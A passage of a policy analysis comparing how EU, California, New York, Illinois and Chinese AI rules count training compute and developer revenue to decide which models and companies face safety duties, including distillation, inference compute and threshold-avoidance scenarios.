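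Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. It teaches a model to follow instructions or to handle a particular field, and in most cases it refines abilities that the model already has. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to know when fine-tuning becomes large enough to amount to further training of the whole model. They used the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that relates compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In their calculation, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Random variation in loss is about 1%, so they treated a fall of 2% as the smallest improvement that one can reliably detect. The compute needed for it is:

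0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

By this measure, a developer would have to add about 14.4% to the original training compute to produce a detectable improvement. The 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning in the first example is 22% of the text training compute, so it should be enough.

The estimate assumes that fine-tuning works like additional pre-training, which is often untrue. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. The laws would count such a small addition correctly, but it would hardly change a model's total under any of them, even if it made the model much better at something dangerous.

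### Distillation

When a small "student" model is distilled from a larger "teacher", the European Commission does not count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. However, under its rule on private synthetic data, it does count the compute the teacher uses to generate such data for the student.

Take a teacher with 200 billion active parameters that its developer trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its own training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Now let it write 10 trillion tokens of private text for a student with 20 billion active parameters. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six:

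- training the student: 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- writing the text: 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's EU count is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold, and most of it comes from the teacher generating text. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly four times the threshold. The state definitions probably cover only the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP used for the student's own training, so the EU counts over four times as much compute for the same model.

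A company that distils its own teacher faces a further uncertainty in Europe about whether the student is a new model or a later version of the teacher. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes the provider's later work, and the Commission names distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. If the student is a later version of a systemic-risk teacher, it belongs to the teacher's class regardless of its own training compute. If it had its own large pre-training run, it is a new model and benefits from the exclusion of the teacher's training compute. That exclusion would have little purpose if every student inherited its teacher's class, so students trained from scratch seem likely to count as new models. A company that cuts down its teacher and retrains what is left has a weaker case.

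Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods of reusing models can reduce training compute by up to about ten times. At that rate, a student with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could match a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch. But "up to" is important, because the evidence behind the estimate measures several different things:

- Orca, a language model with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
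- TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, but a smaller model does not save training compute in the same proportion.
- Agents that learned by reinforcement from existing agents matched the performance of agents trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
- In a comparison of language models at equal performance, the best distilled ones used 60% less compute than ordinary ones.

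The last comparison is the closest to the legal question, and it shows a saving of a factor of 2.5. The EU's treatment of private synthetic data can reduce the saving further, because some estimates count only the student's training, which in the example above is less than a quarter of the student's EU total. A factor of ten is therefore better treated as the high end for distillation than as typical.

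### What New York lost with its distillation clause

The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. The second was a model distilled from one of these, if its own final training run cost more than $5 million. The act applies the $5 million test only to distilled models, although Cooley describes it as a spending test for any single frontier model.

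Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10^26 operations cost around $100 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could cover a distilled model made with one-twentieth of the compute in the main threshold. As computation became cheaper, $5 million would have bought more operations, so the clause would have covered fewer models.

A company might spend $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and sell a distilled version that cost $8 million to train. Under the original act, the distilled version would itself have been a frontier model. Before releasing it, the company would have had to adopt and publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least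 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The March 2026 amendment to New York's law removed both the dollar tests and the distillation clause. The company is still a frontier developer because it trained the large model, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must still manage the risks of using that model internally. The distilled version, which is the one customers use, is no longer a frontier model. Its release requires no transparency report, and the duty to report critical safety incidents does not cover incidents that involve only that version.

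Even the original act would probably not have applied to a smaller company that copied someone else's model by distillation. Its duties covered only developers whose total spending exceeded $100 million, and a company would have needed 13 distilled models at $8 million each to pass that figure. The definition of distillation also covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from given examples, and only student models with capabilities similar to the teacher's. A developer could have argued that its student was clearly weaker and so fell outside the definition.

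In her memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul objected in general terms that the bill would impose broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". The firm reports that the amendments aligned the act with California's. As a result, developers have one definition to follow in both states, and neither state has a rule for distilled models, although New York had already written one.

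### Model expansion

A developer can also add untrained parameters to a finished model and then train the enlarged version. This model expansion saves compute because the new model starts with some of what the old one learned. Pistillo and Villalobos put the savings at 20% to 76%.

The top of that range comes from DeiT-B, which classifies images. In the same experiment, expansion saved 39.2% for BERT-Base and 59.9% for GPT-Base, both small language models by today's standards. Another method saved 44.7% for BERT-Base and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium. A fairer estimate for language models is therefore between a fifth and three-fifths, which would still need testing on models near 10^25 FLOP.

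The European Commission now counts the training behind all of a model's parameters, including those inherited from an earlier model or combined by merging several models. A developer that expands a model therefore can't count only the second stage of training, as might have seemed possible when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. A model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP before expansion and 5 × 10^24 afterwards has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is probably the same under the state definitions when one developer does both stages, because adding and training new parameters is a material modification of a preceding foundation model.

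Expansion can still reduce the compute needed to train a model, even when every operation is counted. If a model would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch and expansion halves that, the developer gets an equally capable model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Better training methods ordinarily have this effect, and more detailed counting rules cannot correct it. Only a lower threshold or a test that measures capability directly would bring the model back within the rules.

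### Computation at the time of use

A developer can also improve a trained model's answers by using more computation when the model is run, for instance by letting it reason at length or by generating a thousand answers and selecting the best. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging rules attach no duty to this computation. The state rules attach none either, because their definitions count only computation used to train a model.

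Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each request can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. Their baseline is the compute that a model of a given size would normally use on a request if its developer had divided training compute efficiently between size and data. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might normally use about 10^11 FLOP on a request. At 10^14 FLOP per request, it could perform roughly like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

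Their evidence includes experiments in which models answered the same question many times. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. If that rate held, a thousand times as many attempts would be worth 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, times the training compute, which fits their estimate of about two orders of magnitude. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in attempts also replaced a little over two orders of magnitude of training compute.

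Most abilities stop improving after that point, but mathematics and coding are exceptions. For these, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that five to six extra orders of magnitude of compute when the model is used can replace three to four in training. The coding exception complicates a safety law because skill at coding also helps with cyberattacks.

Cost may limit the use of this technique. A developer pays for training once but pays for extra computation on every request, so a product that needs a thousand times as much computation for each answer may be too expensive to sell widely. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that this could make the technique less of a concern than their figures suggest. Cost is less of an obstacle for a few valuable requests. A company searching for a flaw in one important program, or a laboratory working on one research problem, may be willing to pay for a million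 attempts.

Ansari argues that the problem has grown since then. He believes training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier because of longer reasoning, repeated attempts and software that lets models use tools. In his example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass needs perhaps only 10^24 FLOP of training when the model can compute more at the time of use. This matches the earlier estimate of two orders of magnitude but doesn't independently confirm it, because Ansari offers the example as an illustration, not a new measurement.

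This computation would be hard to add to a model's total because it depends on how the model is used. The same model may answer one customer briefly and work for hours for another, and its developer may not know when training begins which use will be common. Solving problems for customers does not raise the model's training total. In Europe, however, the computation does count if it produces private training data. If a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to have a model solve problems in order to train the next model on the solutions, the next model's total rises by 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether the computation counts when a developer first sells the answers and later trains on them.

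## The $500 million revenue test in California, New York and Illinois

Most of the duties that California and New York place on frontier developers apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue, and Illinois now uses the same figure. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act.

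### Whose revenue counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. New York uses the same wording.

The test counts all of a company's revenue, not only its revenue from AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was before the legislature, cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Hardly any of them train frontier models, so the law does not affect them today. But if one of these banks started training one, it would immediately become a large frontier developer, even if it earned nothing from the model. A start-up below the revenue threshold would have only the lighter duties if it trained the same model.

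Neither statute defines "gross revenues". The phrase rules out deducting costs, and nothing limits it to sales in the state or the country. The treatment of sales through a cloud company is less clear. Suppose customers pay $700 million for access to a model on a cloud platform, which keeps 30%. If the developer counts as the seller, its gross revenue is $700 million and the platform's share is a cost. If the platform counts as the seller, the developer's revenue is $490 million, just below the $500 million threshold. Under ordinary accounting rules, which company counts as the seller depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it, and the two companies have some freedom to arrange that in their contract.

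An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", and control can be indirect, through other companies. The developer's parent, its subsidiaries and its parent's other subsidiaries are therefore all affiliates. The definition does not scale revenue to ownership, so if a parent controls a laboratory through a 60% shareholding, all of the parent's revenue counts, not just 60%.

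Joint ventures are harder because neither statute defines control. If two companies each own half of a laboratory but one has the final say, that company's revenue counts. If neither can act without the other, a court could find that both control the laboratory or that neither does. A court might borrow the description of control in US securities rules, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. New York's act includes joint ventures among the "persons" it covers, so the venture itself can be the developer, but this does not settle who controls it.

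A minority investor's revenue usually doesn't count toward the $500 million threshold. If a cloud company owns a fifth of a laboratory's shares, its revenue isn't added to the laboratory's, even if it has invested billions and supplies all the chips. That could change if the cloud company also appointed most of the board or could dictate the budget.

New York will collect some of the information needed to judge such cases. A privately held large frontier developer must give the state a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. However, a company that places itself below $500 million by not counting its biggest investor as an affiliate does not have to file this list, so the state cannot use it to check the company's decision.

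### Duties below the revenue line

The table shows which duties apply to every frontier developer and which apply only to large ones. The Illinois entries come from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) and a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
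| Basic transparency report at release | All | All | All |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
| Published safety framework | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Summaries of risk assessments at release | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel for staff | Large only | No such duty | Large only |
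| Ownership or other disclosure statement filed with the state | No such duty | Large only | Large only |
| Annual independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Large only, from 2028 |

California's SB 53 already requires monthly updates to the employee who makes a report and quarterly summaries for directors, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois reporting channel, which includes both, as an advance on California.

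The table leaves out a few duties that apply to all frontier developers in California and New York. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If they redact part of a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller developers don't have to discuss risk, but this rule bars them from claiming to have tested for bioweapons if they have not.

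The incident duty is narrow. Most incidents qualify only if someone has died or been hurt, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the act does not require a smaller developer to monitor its model for incidents. New York's period can also start when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened. This makes it harder for the developer to delay drawing a conclusion, but does not require it to look for incidents.

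Enforcement is weaker still, because the penalty clauses in California and New York name only large frontier developers. California's allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York's allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, lists New York's fines among the provisions for all frontier developers. The San Francisco company from the earlier example, with $300 million in revenue, would break both laws if it never published a transparency report, but neither act sets a penalty for a company that size. California's attorney general might still sue it under the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

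California's whistleblower protections give smaller developers their most practical reason to comply. A frontier developer of any size may not punish covered employees for reporting a serious danger, or make them sign contracts that forbid such reports. Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue for retaliation and recover lawyers' fees, while New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

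This part of SB 53 also covers more models, because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models of any size. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from a small distilled model that the rest of the law does not cover. But a "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a small laboratory employs nobody in that role, its staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

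### How the figure reached $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. All its duties applied to any developer that had trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. At a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A company with revenue below that amount would have had no duties under the bill, however large its model. The same amendments would have required annual outside audits from 2030.

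In September, legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and dropped the audits, but also created the lower tier. As a result, a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue went from full duties to light ones, while one with $80 million went from no duties to light ones. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

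New York's original test was based on a developer's total spending on computation, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Because that total could never fall, a developer that passed $100 million would have stayed covered. Under the revenue test that replaced it, a developer can leave the upper tier if its annual revenue falls below $500 million, even if its models are still in use.

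The switch also brought in some developers. As chips improve, a company with $10 billion in sales might train a model above 10^26 operations for $60 million. That model would have cost too little to meet New York's original definition of a frontier model, but under the amended law the company is a large frontier developer.

Illinois adopted the $500 million threshold and added the audit that California had dropped, so crossing the threshold now has greater consequences than it did in 2025. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to check their compliance annually. Wilson Sonsini describes this as an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements, which is narrower than an independent test of whether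 the model is safe. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later.

### Large funding and little revenue

A research laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, spend $500 million of it on one training run, and sell $20 million worth of services in the same year. At Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of about $100 million per 10^26 operations, the run would use about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. The laboratory would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because money from selling shares is investment, not revenue.

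Interest on the unspent money might count as revenue, depending on how a court reads "gross". At 4%, $2.5 billion would earn $100 million a year, leaving the laboratory far below the $500 million threshold. It would need to hold $12.5 billion to reach the threshold on interest alone.

Such a laboratory must publish the basic transparency report only if it makes the model available to outsiders. If it uses the model only for its own research, it mainly has to report critical incidents and, in California, protect whistleblowers. It doesn't need a framework for preventing catastrophic risk, although its model may be one of the most powerful in the world.

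This outcome fits poorly with California's stated purpose for the upper tier. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes so that the term "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with $3 billion is well resourced by any normal standard, but yearly revenue measures only what its customers pay.

A laboratory could more plausibly stay below the $500 million threshold by changing the form of a deal than by refusing sales. Turning away $480 million to avoid publishing a safety framework would make little commercial sense. If a cloud company supplies $600 million of computing in exchange for a licence to the model, ordinary accounting treats the value received as revenue, and the laboratory crosses the threshold once it has recorded enough of it in one calendar year. If the cloud company takes shares instead, the laboratory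 records no revenue from the deal and stays in the lower tier, with the same chips and the same model, unless the shares give the cloud company control.

### The wait until the next calendar year

The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company's status for all of 2028 depends on its sales in 2027. A developer could release its first frontier model on 2 January 2027, sell $3 billion of access by December and remain in the lower tier until 1 January 2028. In Illinois the audit duty would follow 90 days later, on 31 March.

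Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how fast a company's revenue can exceed the threshold in such a test. At the beginning of 2025, its run rate was about $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. A run rate is what a company would earn in a year if its recent sales, usually one month's, continued at the same pace, not what it has already earned.

SB 53 was not yet in force, but suppose it had been and that Anthropic had already trained a model above 10^26 operations. Its status in 2025 would have depended on booked revenue for 2024, which the run rate does not reveal. If the run rate had started 2024 at $100 million and grown by the same percentage each month, the total for the year would have been:

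(1,000 − 100) / ln(1,000 / 100) ≈ $391 million

That is below the $500 million threshold. If the run rate had instead risen by the same dollar amount each month, total revenue would have been about $550 million, which is above the threshold. Two companies with the same run rate in January could therefore have different duties for the next twelve months.

On the first path, Anthropic would have spent 2025 in the lower tier. But it began that year at a run rate of $1 billion, so even with no further growth it would have taken in $500 million by the end of June. It kept growing, and was well over the threshold when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with 2025 as the relevant year. The delay probably would have changed little for Anthropic, which said in its letter supporting the bill, reproduced by the Assembly committee, that it already published a risk policy and detailed reports on its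 models. The delay matters more for a fast-growing developer that would publish nothing until the law required it.

The delay also lets a company know on 1 January, or as soon as it closes its books, which duties it has for the year, so a large contract signed in August does not force it to write a framework immediately. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that let developers know early whether the law will cover them and that outsiders can verify. The revenue test does worse on verification, because private companies rarely publish their accounts.

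A developer could stay below $500 million by delaying sales until the new year. For example, a developer heading for $505 million in 2027 could agree with a customer to start a $10 million project in January instead of December. It would then end the year at $495 million and stay in the lower tier throughout 2028. Changing only the invoice date would probably not be enough, since companies normally record revenue when they provide the service.

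The same rule can keep a company in the upper tier after its revenue falls below $500 million. A developer with revenue of $600 million in 2027 and $200 million in 2028 is subject to the full duties for all of 2028 but not in 2029.

### Separating the company that trains from the company that sells

Under the affiliate rule, a group of companies cannot avoid the revenue test by putting its researchers and chips in one firm and its customers in another if the same people control both.

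Elon Musk's AI company xAI illustrates how the test counts revenue across a corporate group. xAI merged with X, the social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the combined business in February 2026. Suppose the group trained its Grok models in one subsidiary and sold them through another. The first subsidiary might record no sales, but because SpaceX controls both, the calculation would include the revenue of the second subsidiary, X and SpaceX. Satellite internet subscriptions alone would take the total far above $500 million.

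Musk already controlled both xAI and SpaceX before the purchase, so a regulator could probably have added their revenue together then too. It would have been less clear whether Tesla's revenue could be added, because Musk runs the company but owns well under half of it. xAI exceeds the threshold either way, but the same question could decide whether a small laboratory meets the test if its founder has similar influence over a larger company.

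The result is different when the seller is independent of the laboratory. Suppose an independent company licenses a model from the laboratory that trained it, sells $2 billion worth of access and pays the laboratory $400 million. The laboratory's revenue is below the $500 million threshold, and the seller, whose revenue is above it, is not a frontier developer because it trained nothing. Neither company is required to have a safety framework for the model, even though it earns $2 billion a year. To arrange this deliberately, the laboratory's owners would have to leave most of the money with a company they do not control, which seems a lot to give up to avoid some paperwork. It could more easily happen unplanned, when a young laboratory signs an exclusive deal with an established firm.

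*More on SB 53* raises a related concern, that revenue thresholds favour large buyers who hand the regulated work to smaller, exempt firms. A retailer could pay a small laboratory $300 million to train a frontier model for it. The statutory definition of a frontier developer may already cover this case, because it includes a person who "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company that orders and pays for a specific training run arguably initiated it, but one that buys access to a finished model did not.

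The affiliate rule applies to revenue but not to compute. Two subsidiaries of a rich parent could therefore split the training and argue, as two unconnected companies could, that neither is a frontier developer, and the parent's revenue would never be counted. California could answer that the parent directed the whole project and is the person who trained the model. New York could rely on its rule about groups acting in concert.

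It is also unclear how the test applies when a whole company is sold. If a firm with $5 billion in revenue buys a small laboratory in June, then on the most natural reading the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer that day, because its new affiliate earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. But if a parent sells a laboratory in December, the text does not specify whether the parent's revenue from that year still counts in January, when the two are no longer affiliates.

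### Cliff effects and the protection of smaller developers

Economists often object to fixed size thresholds because a small change in a company's size can bring a large change in its costs. *More on SB 53* makes this argument against the revenue test, citing a French threshold at fifty employees. It warns that such thresholds distort firms' growth and can mean that fewer challengers grow large enough to compete with the leaders.

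Suppose the full duties cost $5 million a year and a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. Once it passes $500 million, it needs another $25 million in sales to earn back the cost. Its profit would be higher at exactly $500 million than at any point between there and $525 million, so it would have a reason to hold sales at $500 million.

Few frontier developers are likely to face that choice. A company that doubles its sales each year might go from $300 million to $600 million without ending a year near the threshold. Limiting its sales would cost it far more than $5 million. The incentive is stronger for a slow-growing company that stays just under the threshold for several years, or if audits turn out to be expensive.

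Supporters of the exemption reply that the duties burden small companies more. Writing a framework or preparing for an audit costs roughly the same whether a developer has $50 million in revenue or $50 billion. *More on SB 53* concedes that exempting smaller firms may keep the law from protecting incumbents against new competitors. Anthropic's letter says that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not be burdened unnecessarily.

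Anthropic's first point has little force here, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The cost argument is also weaker than it would be for ordinary small businesses, since a developer that can spend around $100 million on a training run can afford to write down how it handles catastrophic risk. Relief is easier to justify for duties with continuing costs, such as the annual audit in Illinois or the share of the regulator's costs that New York charges to large frontier developers.

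Business groups attacked the exemption from the opposite direction. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the Assembly committee that the bill should focus on the model's risk, not the developer's size. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they pointed to DeepSeek. The principle is sound, and *More on SB 53* agrees that a model of this size "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it", but DeepSeek is a weak example. The company reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. That is about one-thirtieth of California's compute threshold, so V3 would stay outside the law even if the legislature abolished the revenue test.

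## China's duties for services offered to the public

DeepSeek trained V3 with too little compute to meet California's test, but it has duties in China because it runs a chatbot that anyone there can use. Article 2 of the central government's Interim Measures, which seven agencies issued in July 2023, covers services that produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the mainland public.

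The article excludes organisations that do not serve the public in China, naming companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and public cultural bodies. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) criticises this list as imprecise. A service that doesn't reach the public in China is outside the general rule anyway, whatever kind of organisation runs it.

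The official Chinese text of the Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), refers to the public *jingnei*, "inside the borders". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's translation of a related Chinese standard, explains in a translators' note that this term means mainland China and excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A Shenzhen company that offers its chatbot only in Hong Kong therefore has no public-facing service under the Measures.

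The exclusion for developers that do not serve the public ends when they launch a public service. Article 7 requires a provider to have used training data and foundation models from lawful sources, and Article 8 sets rules for the people who label data during development. A laboratory that trains a model privately for a year and then opens a chatbot must be able to account for that year's data, so it has a reason to keep records from the start.

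### From the April draft to the July text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI services on 11 April 2023. Companies and lawyers had until 10 May to comment, according to *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023). The draft applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as to services offered to the public, as translated in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Under that wording, a laboratory would have had duties while its model was still under development.

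The Chinese sentence also allows a narrower reading. PwC takes it to cover anyone who develops and uses generative AI products to serve the public, so development and use are covered only when they serve that purpose. Zhong Lun, a law firm, likewise thought that research and in-house use seemed to fall outside the draft, in its commentary *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*. The exclusion in the final version may therefore have confirmed a likely reading more than it narrowed the law, but it still gave developers certainty. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, argue that the exclusion "greatly reduces the compliance burden at the model development stage".

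Most of the other changes also favoured providers. The table includes supply through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to a model.

| Point | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Within the stated scope | Outside, unless the organisation serves the mainland public |
| Supply through an API | Included, along with other ways to "support others" in generating content themselves | Included in the definition of a provider |
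| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any public service | Only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, with no express timing |
| Users' real names | Provider must collect them | No such duty in the Measures |
| Illegal output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months | Provider must correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline |
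| Quality of training data | Provider must ensure it | Provider must take effective measures to increase it |
| Penalty if no other law sets one | Correction or suspension, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | Warning, public criticism, correction or suspension, with no fine |

### Influence on public opinion as a second trigger

Article 17 imposes heavier duties, a security assessment and an algorithm filing, on services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, interprets it using other Chinese rules, which concern services that let the public express opinions or that can move people to take part in specific activities. Its examples include forums, chat rooms, short videos and webcasts.

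A chatbot that answers one person at a time does not clearly have these properties, because its users do not address one another. But the standard that CSET translated is written mainly for services with these properties, supports the filing process, and sets tests for ordinary text and image generators. A company that assumed a popular chatbot was exempt would be taking a serious risk. The case for exemption is much stronger for a public tool that only removes noise from recordings.

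This trigger is hard to plan around because it is vague. A developer cannot calculate how far its service is from being able to mobilise society, unlike its model's distance from a compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP.

The provider must file with the CAC the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the information it will make public, and must update the filing when these change. For generative AI, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), a translation of guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, adds a safety assessment report. The provider may assess itself or hire an outside firm, and must mark each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". The CAC therefore starts from the developer's own account, much as the European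 Commission does with compute.

*China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) notes that the final text no longer expressly requires the assessment before launch. But an app that launches without the right papers can still lose its customers before any regulator acts against it directly. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that a leading app-store operator announced on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that they lacked the licences needed in China, citing earlier rules on synthetic media.

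### What the assessment tests

The national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out 31 risks and a method for testing them. The risks are:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as breaches of copyright or trade secrets
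- seven violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter mainly for services in fields such as medicine and finance

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second bank of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a third bank of questions it should answer. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing to talk about China.

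Other checks concern the training data and the treatment of users. A provider may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The provider must also manually check at least 4,000 items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. If the provider trains on what users type, users must be able to opt out easily, for example within four clicks of the main screen. Guardians must be able to limit children's use.

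None of the 31 risks concerns weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over an AI system. Instructions for making a nerve agent would probably fall under a broad heading, such as endangering national security or content that other laws prohibit, but the provider need not include any questions about them. Even a model's answers on an entire risk can have little effect on its score, because the standard requires only 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with 50 makes up 2.5%, so a model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score about 97.5%, well above the pass mark.

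The 2024 guidance came a little closer to addressing catastrophic risk. One sentence in Chapter 4 told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. However, the required assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, and the 2025 standard has no equivalent of Chapter 4.

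CSET also questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A completed filing is therefore some evidence that a model avoids forbidden speech, but little evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Models kept in-house

Under the Interim Measures, a Beijing laboratory that trained the most capable model in China but used it only for its own research would have nothing to file and no test to pass. Jia and Wang agree with Duan and colleagues that the Measures' exclusion covers this case. Duan and colleagues also apply it to companies that use generative AI internally to make their staff more efficient.

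The Measures do not define "the public" or set a minimum number of users, so it is unclear whether some services offered to large groups are covered. A university might give a chatbot to 40,000 students, or a manufacturer might open one to the employees of all its suppliers. Inside Privacy expects regulators to decide such questions case by case, and warns that a broad reading of public use could make the exclusion for non-public services less clear.

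### Models supplied to other businesses

If the laboratory sells access to a bank and only the bank's analysts use the model, the arrangement is probably outside the Measures. Jia and Wang think the final text opened up business opportunities for services that are not offered to the public. If the bank then puts the model into an app for its customers, the bank is clearly providing a service to the public.

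Commentators disagree about whether a laboratory has duties when another company offers its technology to the public. PwC reads the final text as having dropped indirect provision, which would leave duties only on the company dealing with the public. According to Inside Privacy, both companies could be covered as long as the public in China uses the technology.

Article 22 partly supports the broader reading, because its definition of providers includes those that offer generative AI services "through programmable interfaces and other means". But Article 2 limits "generative AI services" to services for the public. An API that any company can sign up for fits both articles fairly well, while a private contract with a bank that is the laboratory's only customer fits less well.

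It is also unclear whether a service sold only to businesses is offered to the public. Inside Privacy's *China proposes draft measures to regulate generative AI* noted that the April draft did not distinguish between consumers and enterprise customers, and Zhong Lun wanted regulators to clarify the point. The final Measures do not answer this directly, but Article 22 describes users as "organizations and individuals", which weakens the argument that "the public" means only consumers.

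The 2024 guidance made this dispute matter less in practice by requiring a provider that built on another company's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. The bank would have needed a supplier that had filed, whatever the supplier's own duties were. The 2025 standard does not repeat this rule. Article 7 still requires a provider to use foundation models from lawful sources, but it does not specify whether an unfiled model can be lawful.

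### Services offered abroad

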